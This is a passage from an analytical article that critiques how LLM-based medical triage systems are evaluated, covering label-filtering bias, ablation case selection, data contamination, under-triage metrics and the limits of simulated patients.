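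In the second stage, they ran their own triage model on each remaining record, giving it the chief complaint, present illness and past history. They automatically kept a record if the model's choice of department matched the label, and medical professionals reviewed the others. The final dataset had 1,372 records, so they had removed 891.

Yu and colleagues don't explain why the reviewers removed each of these records, or say whether the filtering model was the same as the triage agent they later tested. They list the single website, the simulated patients and several other weaknesses as limitations, but not this filter.

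Yu and colleagues kept every record on which the filtering model agreed with the label, so it must have disagreed on all 891 records they discarded. It therefore matched at most 1,372 of the 2,263 labels, or 60.6%, far below the 87.0% that the tested system scored on the remaining records. A great many of the original labels may have been wrong, or the model may have been much weaker on ordinary records than on the final selection. The filter may also have required a match on the secondary department, which is harder.

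### Partial verification and incorporation bias

Researchers have long known that a diagnostic test should not help decide which cases count or which answers are correct when the test itself is being studied. In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein warned in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that a test could look better than it was unless researchers established the true diagnosis independently of its result. Begg and McNeil (1988), in *Assessment of Radiologic Tests*, listed failure to verify every patient's diagnosis among the main sources of bias in studies of new scans. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, one review of 112 studies in major medical journals found verification bias in 54% of them.

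Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, distinguish several forms of the problem. Partial verification bias arises when patients with a positive test are more likely to receive the definitive check, and the study includes only patients who received it. One example is a study of pain in the lower right abdomen as a sign of appendicitis. All 1,366 children in the study had had their appendix removed. The pain was present in 96% of those who had appendicitis and 95% of those who didn't, so it seems useless for diagnosis. But children without the pain rarely had the operation, so the study left out most of the patients in whom its absence would have been informative.

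Incorporation bias arises when the test result forms part of the reference standard. In a study of a blood test for heart failure, two cardiologists read patients' charts, including their chest X-rays, and decided which patients had the condition. The researchers reported that an enlarged heart on the X-ray was the best clinical predictor of heart failure. Kohn and colleagues point out that this mainly shows that the cardiologists had relied on heart size to make the diagnosis.

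Yu and colleagues' filter has elements of both biases. Whether a person checked a label depended on the model's answer, which is how partial verification bias arises. When the model agreed with the label, that agreement was the evidence that the label was right, which is incorporation bias. The filter differs from partial verification in one respect, because studies with that bias typically drop the unchecked cases and Yu and colleagues kept them.

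The closest parallel is discrepancy analysis, in which researchers compare a new test with an imperfect standard and then recheck only the cases where the two disagree. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, notes that experts typically advise against it because its estimates are biased. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* also gives it as an example of how to introduce bias.

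Rechecking disagreements is still worthwhile if the results are kept out of the main accuracy figure. In *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a study of a test for infections in joint fluid, the researchers investigated disagreements with independent laboratory tests and published their findings, but did not use them to recalculate the panel's accuracy.

### When does filtering inflate the score?

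Removing records with wrong labels is legitimate, because even a perfect system would score only about 90% if one label in ten were wrong. But the filter's effect also depends on what else the reviewers removed.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 records, 100 have the wrong label. A system that picks the right department for 80% of patients would match 720 of the 900 correct labels. It might also match 5 of the 100 wrong ones by making the same mistake as whoever filed the case. The researchers would then keep the 725 agreements without checking them and send the 275 disagreements to reviewers.

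If the reviewers remove only the 95 wrong labels among the disagreements, 905 records remain and the system scores 725/905, or 80.1%. This filter barely distorts the score. If they also discard half of the 180 correctly labelled disagreements because the cases seem debatable, the score rises to 725/815, or 89.0%, although the system is no better. The score rises because equally debatable cases stay in the dataset whenever the system happened to match the label.

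Kohn and colleagues give a real example of how much difficult cases can matter. In two studies of bedside ultrasound for blood clots in the leg, with 146 patients in total, the scan detected every clot and correctly cleared 95% of patients without one. These studies may have left out unclear scans. A third study took 183 consecutive patients and required a yes or no for every scan. It found that the scan detected 70% of clots and correctly cleared 89% of patients without one. The same concern applies to the outpatient referral benchmark that kept only records on which two physicians agreed, although the physicians chose those cases, not the model under test.

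The filter also can't detect an error that the model shares with the label. If a model relied on the stated age of the "eight-year-old" with an intrauterine device, it would choose paediatrics, match the label and validate the record. Kohn and colleagues use a study of 212 people with severe coughs to show how badly shared errors can mislead. Whooping cough was present in 27 of them. The traditional laboratory culture found 8 of these cases and a newer genetic test found 10, with 5 positive on both. Judged against the culture, the genetic test appears to detect 5 cases in 8, or 62.5%, but it actually detected 10 in 27, or 37%. The first figure is too high because both tests tended to miss the same patients.

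### Bounds on the accuracy before filtering

We can't recover the accuracy on the discarded records, but we can calculate bounds on the overall accuracy. Kohn and colleagues describe a similar approach in a study of lung scans for blood clots. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, 55 had the definitive test, which found clots in 5. The other 76 remained well, but some might have had undetected clots. The researchers therefore reported 126/131, or 96%, as an upper limit on how often such a scan correctly ruled out clots.

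The tested system matched about 1,194 of the 1,372 primary-department labels. If it would have matched m of the 891 missing ones, its accuracy on all 2,263 records as originally labelled would be

(1,194 + m) / 2,263

where m could be anything from 0 to 891. This assumes that the reviewers left the labels on the remaining records unchanged.

| Matches among the 891 removed records | Primary-department accuracy on all 2,263 |
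|---|---|
| None | 52.8% |
| About half | 72.4% |
| 775 | 87.0% |
| All | 92.1% |

The corresponding range for secondary departments is 48.8% to 88.2%. The sampling error for the primary department was less than two points in each direction, so the uncertainty from the filter is about ten times as large.

The upper end of the range is hard to believe, because to keep its 87.0% the system would have had to match 775 labels that the filtering model had missed. If the system and the filtering model gave the same answers, and the filter compared primary departments, the accuracy would be at the bottom of the range. The reviewers would then have examined 1,069 disagreements and thrown out 891 of them, or five in every six. But the answers may well have differed, since the filtering model read a complete history and the system had to obtain one by asking questions.

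Some of the original labels were wrong, so none of these figures is the system's true accuracy. For correctly labelled records of this kind, 87.0% would be a reasonable estimate if all 891 labels were wrong, but it is much too high if most were debatable yet right. Yu and colleagues could largely resolve this uncertainty by publishing the reviewers' reasons.

A biased figure can still be useful if the direction of the bias is known. Kohn and colleagues argue that if a study's faults would tend to make a test look better than it is, and the result is poor anyway, the weakness is probably real. The system scored only 65.2% in psychiatry, even after a filter that would usually raise accuracy. A hospital should take that result seriously even if it distrusts the 87.0% figure.

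### A related system on the same website

Hongyan Cheng, ChengZhang Yu and Zhanpeng Jin worked on both Yu and colleagues' paper and Cheng and colleagues' study. The system in Cheng and colleagues' study handles only department triage. One agent rewrites the patient's answers as a history of present illness, another recommends a department and a third chooses the next question. The system talks to a simulated patient for four rounds. The test set was 3,360 records from iiyi.com, covering 9 primary and 62 secondary departments.

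Many of the original records had gaps. Cheng and colleagues used Qwen-plus, a language model from Alibaba, to fill them with details that suited the rest of the record. The simulated patient could then report symptoms that the real patient had never mentioned. Cheng and colleagues don't say whether Qwen-plus was given the department label. If it was, it may have invented symptoms that point to the expected answer. The program that looked for gaps also treated "None" as invalid, although in a past-history field "None" may mean that the patient had been healthy.

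The system follows written rules for choosing between departments. For example, it sends patients with a headache to neurosurgery if they have a history of injury and to neurology if they don't. Another rule sends patients with acute abdominal pain and signs of peritoneal irritation to general surgery. A doctor finds those signs by pressing on the abdomen, so a patient at home could hardly report them. Cheng and colleagues also describe comparing the system's recommendations with the labels and adding rules for frequent errors. They mention no separate set of records for this. If they used the test records, the accuracy partly reflects how well the rules fit those cases.

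Accuracy rose from 85.5% after the first round to 89.2% after the fourth for the primary department, and from 66.6% to 73.9% for the secondary department. The final figures differ slightly in a breakdown of the errors, where the primary department was wrong in 10.4% of cases (right in 89.6%) and both departments were right in 74.2%.

The results vary widely between departments, from 83.2% in internal medicine to 35.4% in oncology and 30.0% in paediatrics. These figures probably count a case as correct only if both levels are right, because 83.2% for a large and supposedly strong department would be hard to reconcile with 89.6% overall. The average across departments, 64.9%, should therefore be compared with the 74.2%, which gives a gap of about 9 points, rather than with 89.6%, which gives a gap of about 25.

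Cheng and colleagues attribute the low scores to small samples and complex symptoms, but the labels may be just as important. Paediatrics is defined by the patient's age and most other departments by the part of the body or the type of treatment, so a child with a stomach complaint could reasonably go under paediatrics or gastroenterology. A patient with a bowel tumour could go under oncology or surgery. If doctors on the website filed such cases inconsistently, no system could predict the labels reliably.

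The high primary accuracy is some evidence in Yu and colleagues' favour. Cheng and colleagues don't mention using their own model to decide which labels to trust, yet a similar system matched nearly 90% of the primary department labels. That makes the bottom of the 52.8% to 92.1% range seem less likely, but it also makes the filter harder to understand. The similar system matched both levels in three out of four records, so it is strange that another of the team's systems gave a different answer for at least 39% of the labels. The filled-in histories and added rules may explain part of the difference. The two studies share authors and a source of records, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

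### An ablation that had to reach 100%

Cheng and colleagues also ran an ablation study, removing parts of the system to see what each contributed. They used 258 cases that they call "challenging yet solvable", in which the full system's first recommendation was wrong and its last was right.

Cheng and colleagues describe the results as "unequivocal", but the way they chose the cases guaranteed that the full system would score 0% in the first round and 100% in the fourth. They compared the full system with versions that lacked one or both sets of rules. The first-round figures below are each version's final score minus its reported gain.

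| Version | First round | Fourth round |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0% | 100% |
| Rules for questioning only | 30.2% | 62.0% |
| Rules for comparing departments only | 31.4% | 57.8% |
| Neither set of rules | 26.7% | 45.3% |

From the first round alone, one would conclude that the full set of rules made the system much worse. That conclusion would be as unsafe as the one Cheng and colleagues draw from the fourth round, because the selection of cases fixed the full system's score in both rounds. Any other version that sometimes gave different answers, whether better or worse, would almost certainly score below 100% on these cases. That includes the version without the agent that writes up the history, which finished 33.1 points behind.

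The three reduced versions are easier to compare with one another, because Cheng and colleagues didn't use those versions' results to select the cases. Using either set of rules alone scored 12 to 17 points higher than using no rules, which is modest evidence that the rules help with cases of this kind. A fair test of the full system would run every version on all 3,360 records, or on difficult cases that clinicians chose without seeing any system's answers.

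### Have the models seen the records before?

Yu and colleagues note that anyone can view the records on iiyi.com. Companies train language models on text from the web, so the training data may include some of the test cases and their departments. This problem, called data contamination, could let a model score well by reproducing memorized answers, which would not help with a new patient. Using records from the last five years offers little protection, because many were probably online before developers finished training the models.

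Researchers usually look for contamination by comparing a model's scores on material published before and after its training data ends. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for 38 models, using 2,756 cases from Chinese and English medical forums. The models gave advice on each case, and a grading program scored the advice against points from physicians' replies. Thirty-two of the models scored lower on the later cases, and the largest drop was 3.99%. *LiveClin* (2026) reports a larger drop for GPT-5, which correctly answered up to 45.0% of cases published within its training period and nearly 10 percentage points fewer of those published afterwards.

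These drops may have causes other than contamination. Medical knowledge changes, so a model may do worse on recent cases because it hasn't learned about a new drug or guideline. Yan and colleagues found that giving models access to current medical information recovered much of the loss, which suggests that outdated knowledge was an important cause. Later cases might also be harder.

A comparison of accuracy on records uploaded before and after training would be easier to interpret for department triage, because the specialty that treats a stiff neck or a cataract rarely changes. If accuracy fell sharply on the later records, memorization would be a likely explanation. Yu and colleagues report no such comparison. Their system converses with a simulated patient instead of reading the original text, which probably makes recall less likely, though a distinctive combination of symptoms could still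 trigger it.

Private test cases offer another check for contamination. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark for the safety of medical advice, published 30% of its cases and kept 70% private. To see how contamination would affect scores, the researchers gave one system the published cases and expert answers along with each question, and trained another, a small medical model, on the published material. Both scored almost perfectly on the public cases and clearly worse on the private ones. A large gap of this kind in a commercial system would be a warning sign.

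### What old records are good for

Despite these faults, it makes sense to begin with past records. They cost little to collect, and a mistaken recommendation can't hurt anyone. There are also many of them, so they can reveal problems in departments that a small trial would barely cover.

Researchers can also rerun the same records after every change to a system. Comparing the old and new versions this way is more trustworthy than relying on a single accuracy figure, because both are scored against the same faulty labels. If the new version matches 40 more records than the old one, faulty labels could explain the whole gain only if they favoured the new version. This can happen, for instance if an earlier copy of the new version helped to select the records, but it is less of a concern than in a comparison between two separate studies.

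Other teams need the data to repeat the test. Yu and colleagues have published their code but can't redistribute the records, which they offer on reasonable request. A list of record identifiers, with each record's original label and review outcome, would let others reconstruct the filter without another copy of any patient's history.

### Better labels

The most direct remedy is to have several clinicians independently choose a department for each patient from a particular hospital's list, without seeing the original label or the system's answer. Their choices would provide a reference standard that the system did not influence. They would also show how often experienced clinicians disagree, which limits the accuracy anyone can realistically expect.

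Relabelling thousands of records is expensive, but a random sample of both agreements and disagreements would go a long way. Suppose, for illustration, that the model had agreed with 1,300 of the 2,263 labels and disagreed with 963. Clinicians relabel 100 records from each group. They find that the model chose well in 95 of the 100 agreements and in 40 of the 100 disagreements. The estimated accuracy is

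(1,300 × 0.95 + 963 × 0.40) / 2,263 = 71.6%

with a margin of error of about 5 points in each direction. With 200 relabelled records, the researchers would have a far narrower range than 52.8% to 92.1%, and they would also have checked some of the labels that the model agreed with.

Cases on which the clinicians disagree should stay in the dataset, because these patients most need help choosing a department. Researchers could count as correct any department that at least two clinicians chose, or report the disputed cases separately. A system might score 95% on clear cases and 60% on disputed ones, and a hospital would want to know both figures and how many of its own cases are likely to be disputed.

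The clinicians and the system should have only the information available before the visit. Researchers can remove examination findings, test results and diagnoses from an old record, but even the chief complaint is usually a doctor's summary. Hospitals would do better to save what patients write when they book, along with their age and sex, and ask clinicians to choose a department from that. Later chart review could show what illness the patient had, but someone whose chest pain proves to be reflux may still have been right to see a cardiologist first.

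## Does sending patients to the right department make triage safe?

Better labels would make department accuracy more trustworthy, but the metric would still count every error equally and wouldn't measure how soon a patient needs care. If Yu and colleagues' system recommends cardiology to someone having a heart attack, and that person books the next free appointment, the recommendation can still count as correct.

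The Triager stops running once the system has settled on a department, which adds to the risk. If a patient first mentioned chest pain in the twelfth round, while answering a question about old illnesses, the Recipient would add it to the draft history, but no agent has the task of changing the department or telling the patient to call an ambulance. The safety instructions that Yu and colleagues describe cover only invented information, leading questions and false certainty.

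### Two systems with the same accuracy

Suppose two systems each direct 1,000 patients, and both choose the right department for 87% of them. In each group, 20 patients are having a heart attack and belong in the emergency department. System A's 130 errors are all between neighbouring clinics, such as orthopaedics and rehabilitation. System B makes 120 errors of that kind and also sends 10 of the heart attack patients to a routine gastroenterology clinic because they described their pain as indigestion.

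To tell them apart, we can give each kind of error a cost. Let a mix-up between neighbouring clinics cost 1, roughly one wasted visit, and let a missed heart attack cost c:

total cost = clinic mix-ups + c × missed heart attacks

The table uses c = 100. Its last row shows System B after its developers fix 80 of the clinic mix-ups but none of the missed heart attacks.

| System | Accuracy | Clinic mix-ups | Missed heart attacks | Total cost |
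|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 87.0% | 130 | 0 | 130 |
| B | 87.0% | 120 | 10 | 1,120 |
| B, improved | 95.0% | 40 | 10 | 1,040 |

People will disagree about the right value of c, but the ranking doesn't depend much on it. System B's errors do more harm than System A's for any c above 1. The improved version's errors do more harm than System A's for any c above 9, even though it is eight points more accurate. Few people would set c as low as 9, which would make a missed heart attack only nine times as bad as a wasted visit.

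### Under-triage, over-triage and rare emergencies

Under-triage means rating a patient's need as less urgent than it is, and over-triage means rating it as more urgent. Sensitivity for emergencies is the share of true emergencies that the system recognises:

sensitivity = emergencies recognised / all emergencies

System A's sensitivity is 100% and System B's is 50%, so System B under-triages half of its emergencies. Some researchers divide by all patients instead of by emergencies, which would give System B an under-triage rate of 10 in 1,000, or 1%. The 50% and 1% rates describe the same ten people, so a reader needs to know which denominator the researchers used.

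Published under-triage rates also depend on whether they cover all cases or only high-risk ones. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which tested models on questions about breathing problems, reports both rates. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4.7% of all 150 cases and 8% of the 50 high-risk ones, while Grok 4.1 under-triaged 13.3% and 22%.

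The most urgent cases are so rare that they hardly affect a system's average accuracy. In *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) analysed 5.3 million adult visits to 21 emergency departments in northern California. Only 0.6% of visits were assigned the most urgent of the index's five levels. A system that got all of these patients wrong would lose only 0.6 percentage points of overall accuracy.

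At that rate, a set of 1,372 records would contain about nine such patients. Even if a system recognised all nine, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate would extend to about 34%. Researchers would need roughly 370 emergencies with no misses to bring the upper limit below 1%, which means collecting nearly 60,000 ordinary visits. Emergencies would probably be even rarer in an outpatient booking service.

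Researchers therefore usually include a high proportion of emergencies in their tests. This gives a better estimate of sensitivity but makes over-triage look like a smaller problem than it would be in practice. Suppose a chatbot recognises every emergency and wrongly sends 4% of other patients to the emergency department. Among 10,000 patients with 60 emergencies, it would send all 60 and another 398 who didn't need to go. Only about one in eight of the people it sent would have an emergency.

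### Recent chatbots on urological emergencies

Real systems can also be equally accurate but make different errors. For *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 short cases in ten categories, such as testicular torsion and acute urinary retention. Half of the patients needed immediate emergency care. The team gave each case to six chatbots three times, in Chinese. Two urologists sorted the 900 answers into emergency department, routine outpatient visit or observation at home.

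Overall accuracy was 89.1%. Kimi 3.0 and Ant Afu, a Chinese health chatbot, each got 17 of their 150 answers wrong. Kimi's recommendation was not urgent enough (under-triage) in 9 of them and too urgent (over-triage) in 8, while Ant Afu's was not urgent enough in 4 and too urgent in 13. If under-triage is weighted five times as heavily as over-triage, Kimi's errors add up to 53 and Ant Afu's to 33. The gap comes from a handful of cases, so it is weak evidence that Ant Afu is safer, but comparing accuracy alone would miss it.

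Four of the six chatbots recognised the emergencies every time. Kimi missed 1 of 75 emergency answers and Claude Opus 4.8 missed 5. All were less reliable at distinguishing patients who could stay at home from those who needed an outpatient visit. Cai and colleagues note that sending everyone to the emergency department would also catch every emergency and would be 50% accurate on these cases.

Models sometimes chose the right department but gave unsafe advice. One case described a man with a trapped, swollen and discoloured foreskin. Kimi and DeepSeek V4 correctly told him to go to the emergency department, but they also gave him detailed instructions for trying to push the foreskin back himself. Both urologists judged this unsafe because repeated failed attempts could delay his treatment.

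### Urgency and destination in the same patients

Written cases tend to be clearer than real ones. Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, used records of 39,375 visits to a university hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece. Twenty-five emergency physicians had given each patient an Emergency Severity Index level on arrival. Seven models received each patient's age and symptoms, plus vital signs and level of consciousness if the physicians had recorded them. The models had to assign an urgency level, choose one of 15 destinations in the hospital and predict whether the patient would be admitted.

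The table shows the four models that chose destinations best. Weighted kappa here measures agreement with the physicians' urgency levels.

| Model | Same destination | Same urgency level | Weighted kappa for urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.1% | 48.0% | 0.402 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 66.8% | 59.4% | 0.467 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 64.5% | 43.6% | 0.465 |
| Grok 4.0 | 63.8% | 34.2% | 0.261 |

Grok was about three points behind the best model at choosing a destination, but it matched the physicians' urgency level in barely a third of cases. A hospital that compared these models on destination alone would see little difference between them. All seven models tended to rate patients as more urgent than the physicians did.

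Nedos and colleagues report in their abstract that DeepSeek and Claude both had a weighted kappa of about 0.467 and an accuracy of 61.7%. The detailed results give Claude a kappa of 0.402 and don't include the 61.7% figure. These are probably more reliable, since DeepSeek did clearly better than Claude on urgency in a separate comparison on matched patients. The researchers also excluded answers that were in the wrong format or named a clinic that didn't exist, which removed 3,794 patients from DeepSeek's results. Counting those patients as failures would lower DeepSeek's agreement on urgency from 59.4% to 53.7%.

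Two of the 15 destinations, the Shock Room for the most critically ill and Fast Track for minor problems, depend on severity instead of specialty. Claude's F1 score was 0.872 for ophthalmology but only 0.185 for the Shock Room. Claude sent many of the patients who belonged in the Shock Room or Fast Track to internal medicine. In a dataset labelled only by specialty, that choice would probably have counted as correct for some of the Shock Room patients.

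Nedos and colleagues suggest that missing vital signs contributed to the weak results. But they also report that vital signs were missing mainly for patients with clearly minor complaints, so the missing data can explain only part of the weak results. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

*Patient Triage and Guidance in Emergency Departments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier study, tested urgency assessment and department choice on different patients. To assess urgency, GPT-4o calculated the Modified Early Warning Score from 1,854 sets of measurements. The score gives up to 3 points each for blood pressure, heart rate, breathing rate, temperature and level of consciousness. At first, GPT-4o's total was correct 63.4% of the time. The researchers found that it sometimes added wrongly or mistook one reading for another. After they rewrote the instructions, its total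 was correct 96.2% of the time. When it chose departments, 92.6% of its answers were acceptable.

In 2025 this was a useful sign that instructions matter, but the urgency test mostly measured arithmetic. A patient having a heart attack can be fully alert, with a systolic blood pressure of 130, a pulse of 88, 16 breaths a minute and a normal temperature. The correct score for that patient is 1, below the thresholds of 3 or 5 that different hospitals treat as a warning, so a model could calculate the score correctly and still miss the emergency. The study also couldn't show how often a correct department went with a correct urgency level, because no patient appeared in both tests.

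### The ChatGPT Health evaluation

The most widely discussed result on urgency comes from *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), which reported that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies. Ranji, in *Analyzing New Research on LLMs and Patient Triage*, called this "a clear patient safety risk" and advised patients not to use public chatbots for triage.

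Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 30 clinical scenarios in two versions each, one with vital signs or test results and one without. They made 16 variants of each version by changing the patient's race and gender, adding a remark that might sway the judgement of urgency, or adding an obstacle to getting care. This produced 960 answers. They instructed the chatbot to answer with a single letter, from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), with C meaning a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours. They also instructed it to choose even if it would normally ask a question first.

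The 51.6% under-triage rate comes from 33 errors in 64 answers about only two illnesses. A worsening asthma attack accounted for 28 of the errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, accounted for the other five. During peer review, the team added stroke, severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta, and ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 answers about them. Pooling the six illnesses would give an under-triage rate of 17%, but that figure depends just as heavily on which illnesses the researchers chose.

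The *Peer Review File* (2026) contains much the same criticism. One referee pointed out that the variants had little effect on the answers, so the 960 answers weren't 960 separate tests. An ordinary confidence interval based on 64 independent cases would therefore be far too narrow.

In their reply to another referee, Ramaswamy and colleagues suggested that extreme cases may be scarce in the training data. That doesn't fit the extra cases well, because ChatGPT Health recognised a torn aorta every time, even though it is much rarer than an asthma attack. The two illnesses it missed were still developing. In its explanations, it often cited reassuring signs, such as the asthma patient's ability to speak in full sentences. It also sent patients who could have stayed at home to a doctor in 64.8% of answers.

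OpenAI told Pulse Today that the study didn't reflect how people typically use the product. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the format mattered by giving the original cases, without the 16 variants, to six other models. The results below are for the four asthma and ketoacidosis cases that produced the 51.6% figure.

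| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with explanation | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter | 20.8% |

In the 50% row, every answer scored as under-triage had received a C. For the ketoacidosis patient without test results, the models typically advised checking glucose and ketones immediately, seeing a doctor that day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't measure them. The scale has no level for "today", so the language models that scored the answers put this advice under "within 24 to 48 hours".

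The answer format can also have the opposite effect. In a separate experiment with a different asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers but in none of the 25 single-letter answers.

This is a strong objection to reading 51.6% as the share of emergencies that ChatGPT Health would miss in everyday use. It doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe, since Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test it. Asking for prose may change the advice as well as its score. The six models rated the asthma patient without measurements as less urgent than an emergency in most of their answers, whatever the format. The physician who checked the scoring for Fraile Navarro and colleagues doubted that this patient needed the emergency department.

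### How reliable are clinicians' own urgency ratings?

Human triage is far from a perfect standard. Sax and colleagues compared the urgency level patients were given on arrival with the tests, drugs and intensive care they later received. By this measure, staff under-triaged 3.3% of patients and over-triaged 28.9%. They recognised only 66% of the critically ill. The under-triage rate looks low by comparison because it is a share of all 5.3 million visits, not only those of the critically ill.

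The comparison is harsh on the staff, who could not always have known what each patient would later need. In one large group of under-triaged patients, half had received concentrated glucose, which usually treats low blood sugar, a condition that can develop after arrival. But under-triage rates varied threefold between the 21 hospitals, so differences in practice probably matter too.

Clinicians also disagree when they have the same information. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026), 50 clinicians rated 112 written psychiatric cases on a four-level scale, with five to eight ratings per case. Two clinicians rating the same case chose the same level 63.1% of the time, and most disagreements were between neighbouring levels.

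A model that matches one clinician's rating 60% of the time might therefore be doing about as well as a second clinician would. Nedos and colleagues can't tell whether this was true in Thessaloniki, because they didn't have a second physician rate the same patients independently. DeepSeek's 59.4% measures agreement with particular physicians, and in some of the other 40.6% of cases the triage level the model chose may have been equally defensible.

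Chatbots should recognise clear emergencies despite the disagreement over the middle levels. The 15 chatbots in Weilnhammer and colleagues' test under-triaged 5.5% of the cases designed as emergencies, and 8.1% of the cases that at least three-quarters of the clinicians had rated as emergencies. Of all their errors, 97.1% overstated the urgency. But the chatbots reported high confidence in their answers for all 23 missed emergencies, so a hospital couldn't rely on reported confidence to decide when a nurse should step in.

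### Will a doctor catch the mistake?

It is reasonable to argue that most errors in department triage matter little, because a doctor will still see the patient. A rehabilitation doctor who sees someone with a stiff neck can treat it or refer the patient to orthopaedics, in which case the patient loses a morning and pays a second fee.

Some evidence suggests that mistakes in urgency also often do little harm. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2% and no serious adverse events attributed to the tools. The study with the highest rate covered 877 assessments. If emergencies were as rare there as the most urgent level was in California, it would have included only five or six, too few for the absence of serious harm to be very reassuring.

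The defence also assumes that the patient reaches the doctor in time. Cardiology is the right department for a heart attack patient, but an appointment next week is too late. Sax and colleagues cite research linking under-triage to delayed care, more illness and more deaths.

Wrong advice can delay care by persuading a worried patient to wait. One of Cai and colleagues' cases was a 58-year-old with diabetes who had numbness and swelling around the perineum and a low fever. These can be early signs of Fournier gangrene, a fast-spreading infection that needs surgery within 24 hours of arrival at hospital. Claude attributed the numbness partly to diabetes and recommended a routine clinic visit "today or tomorrow". It advised emergency care only if the fever passed 38.5 °C, the swelling spread or the pain became substantial. A patient who met none of these conditions might feel reassured and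 stay at home.

Family and friends can add to the false reassurance. In borderline cases, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested remarks that might sway the chatbot, including ones from a relative or friend playing down the symptoms. Recommendations shifted in 13.3% of answers with a swaying remark, compared with 3.3% without one. Cai and colleagues note that most of the shifts were towards less urgent care.

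Patients may not follow advice to seek emergency care, even when it is correct. In one study in the systematic review, 53% of the patients whom a tool rated as emergencies made no emergency visit within 48 hours, though some may have gone elsewhere or not needed to go. If a tool raises too many false alarms, patients may learn to ignore it, so developers can't simply have it send everyone to the emergency department.

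A system like Yu and colleagues' could check for danger signs before it asks about departments and again after every answer. Testing that check would require several hundred emergency cases, including some that develop slowly, and enough ordinary patients to measure false alarms. The researchers should report the number of missed emergencies separately from department accuracy.

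## What changes when a simulated patient is replaced by a person?

A language model could simulate several hundred emergencies for such a test in a day, along with thousands of ordinary consultations, while an outpatient clinic might need years to collect that many emergencies. Yu and colleagues used simulated patients in all their consultations, so their results depend on how closely a model's answers resemble a sick person's.

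### How a simulated patient works

The language model that plays the patient starts with the main complaint and reveals other details from the medical record only when the interviewing system asks about them. It then finds the relevant passage in the record and rephrases it in the first person. Some developers withhold the diagnosis from the model because the patient wouldn't know it and the model might reveal it.

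The record doesn't contain an answer to every question. If the system asks about numbness and the doctor wrote nothing about it, the simulated patient has to say it doesn't know or make up an answer. An invented "no" would then enter the written history as if a real patient had denied the symptom.

In *VeriSim*, Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues (2026) criticise most patient simulators for assuming an "idealized patient" who gives an accurate, coherent and complete history when asked. Real patients forget when a symptom began, dwell on the wrong one, go off topic or hide their drinking out of shame. Some exaggerate out of fear, and many don't know the medical terms. In one study that *VeriSim* cites, people recalled only 17.4% of the strokes found on brain scans. Real patients can also lose interest and close the app, which a simulated patient never does.

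A simulated patient also has an advantage over a new patient, because a doctor has already helped to tell the story. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between a patient's first account and a medically usable description. The purpose of history-taking is to close this gap, which is important for diagnosis. In a classic outpatient study, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the history matched the final one in 66 of 80 new patients.

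In Yu and colleagues' neck-pain case, the simulated patient could report a sharp cramp on the right side that eased after ten minutes' rest. A doctor had probably asked several questions to get those details. The system under test is supposed to elicit such details itself, but when the simulated patient is based on a record, a doctor has already done much of that work.

### Making the patient harder to interview

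Mansouri and colleagues built a simulator that reproduces some of the difficulty of interviewing real patients. It has separate settings for memory, health literacy, emotional state, communication style, social and cultural barriers, and reasoning. A patient with a high reasoning setting might read about lupus online and insist that they have it. A patient with poor memory and low health literacy says "I don't know... maybe last week?" instead of "three days ago, Tuesday morning."

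A model playing a confused patient may invent symptoms, so a second program checks each answer before it reaches the interviewing model. The program splits the answer into separate medical claims and compares them with the patient's record. It accepts "My chest feels heavy" if the record mentions chest pain, but rejects "I take my diabetes pill" if the patient has no diabetes. After a rejection, the simulated patient has to answer again.

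The team used 300 cases and gave each patient two of the six difficulties. Seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, played the doctor. Their diagnostic accuracy was 15 to 25 percentage points lower than with cooperative patients, and their conversations were 34% to 55% longer. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters lost 1.4 times as much accuracy as those with 70 billion or more. That is a concern for Yu and colleagues' system, which runs on models with 8 to 20 billion parameters.

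The drop in accuracy depends on how difficult the researchers make the patients. A single difficulty lowered accuracy by 9.7 points, and nobody has established which settings match the people in a hospital waiting room. Raising the difficulty from level 0 to level 3, on a scale from 0 to 4, also reduced faithfulness to the record from 99.6% to 93.3%, so wrong facts may explain a little of the lost accuracy. Still, most of the medical content stayed the same, and the models diagnosed much less accurately when the patient was vague.

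### The Oxford trial

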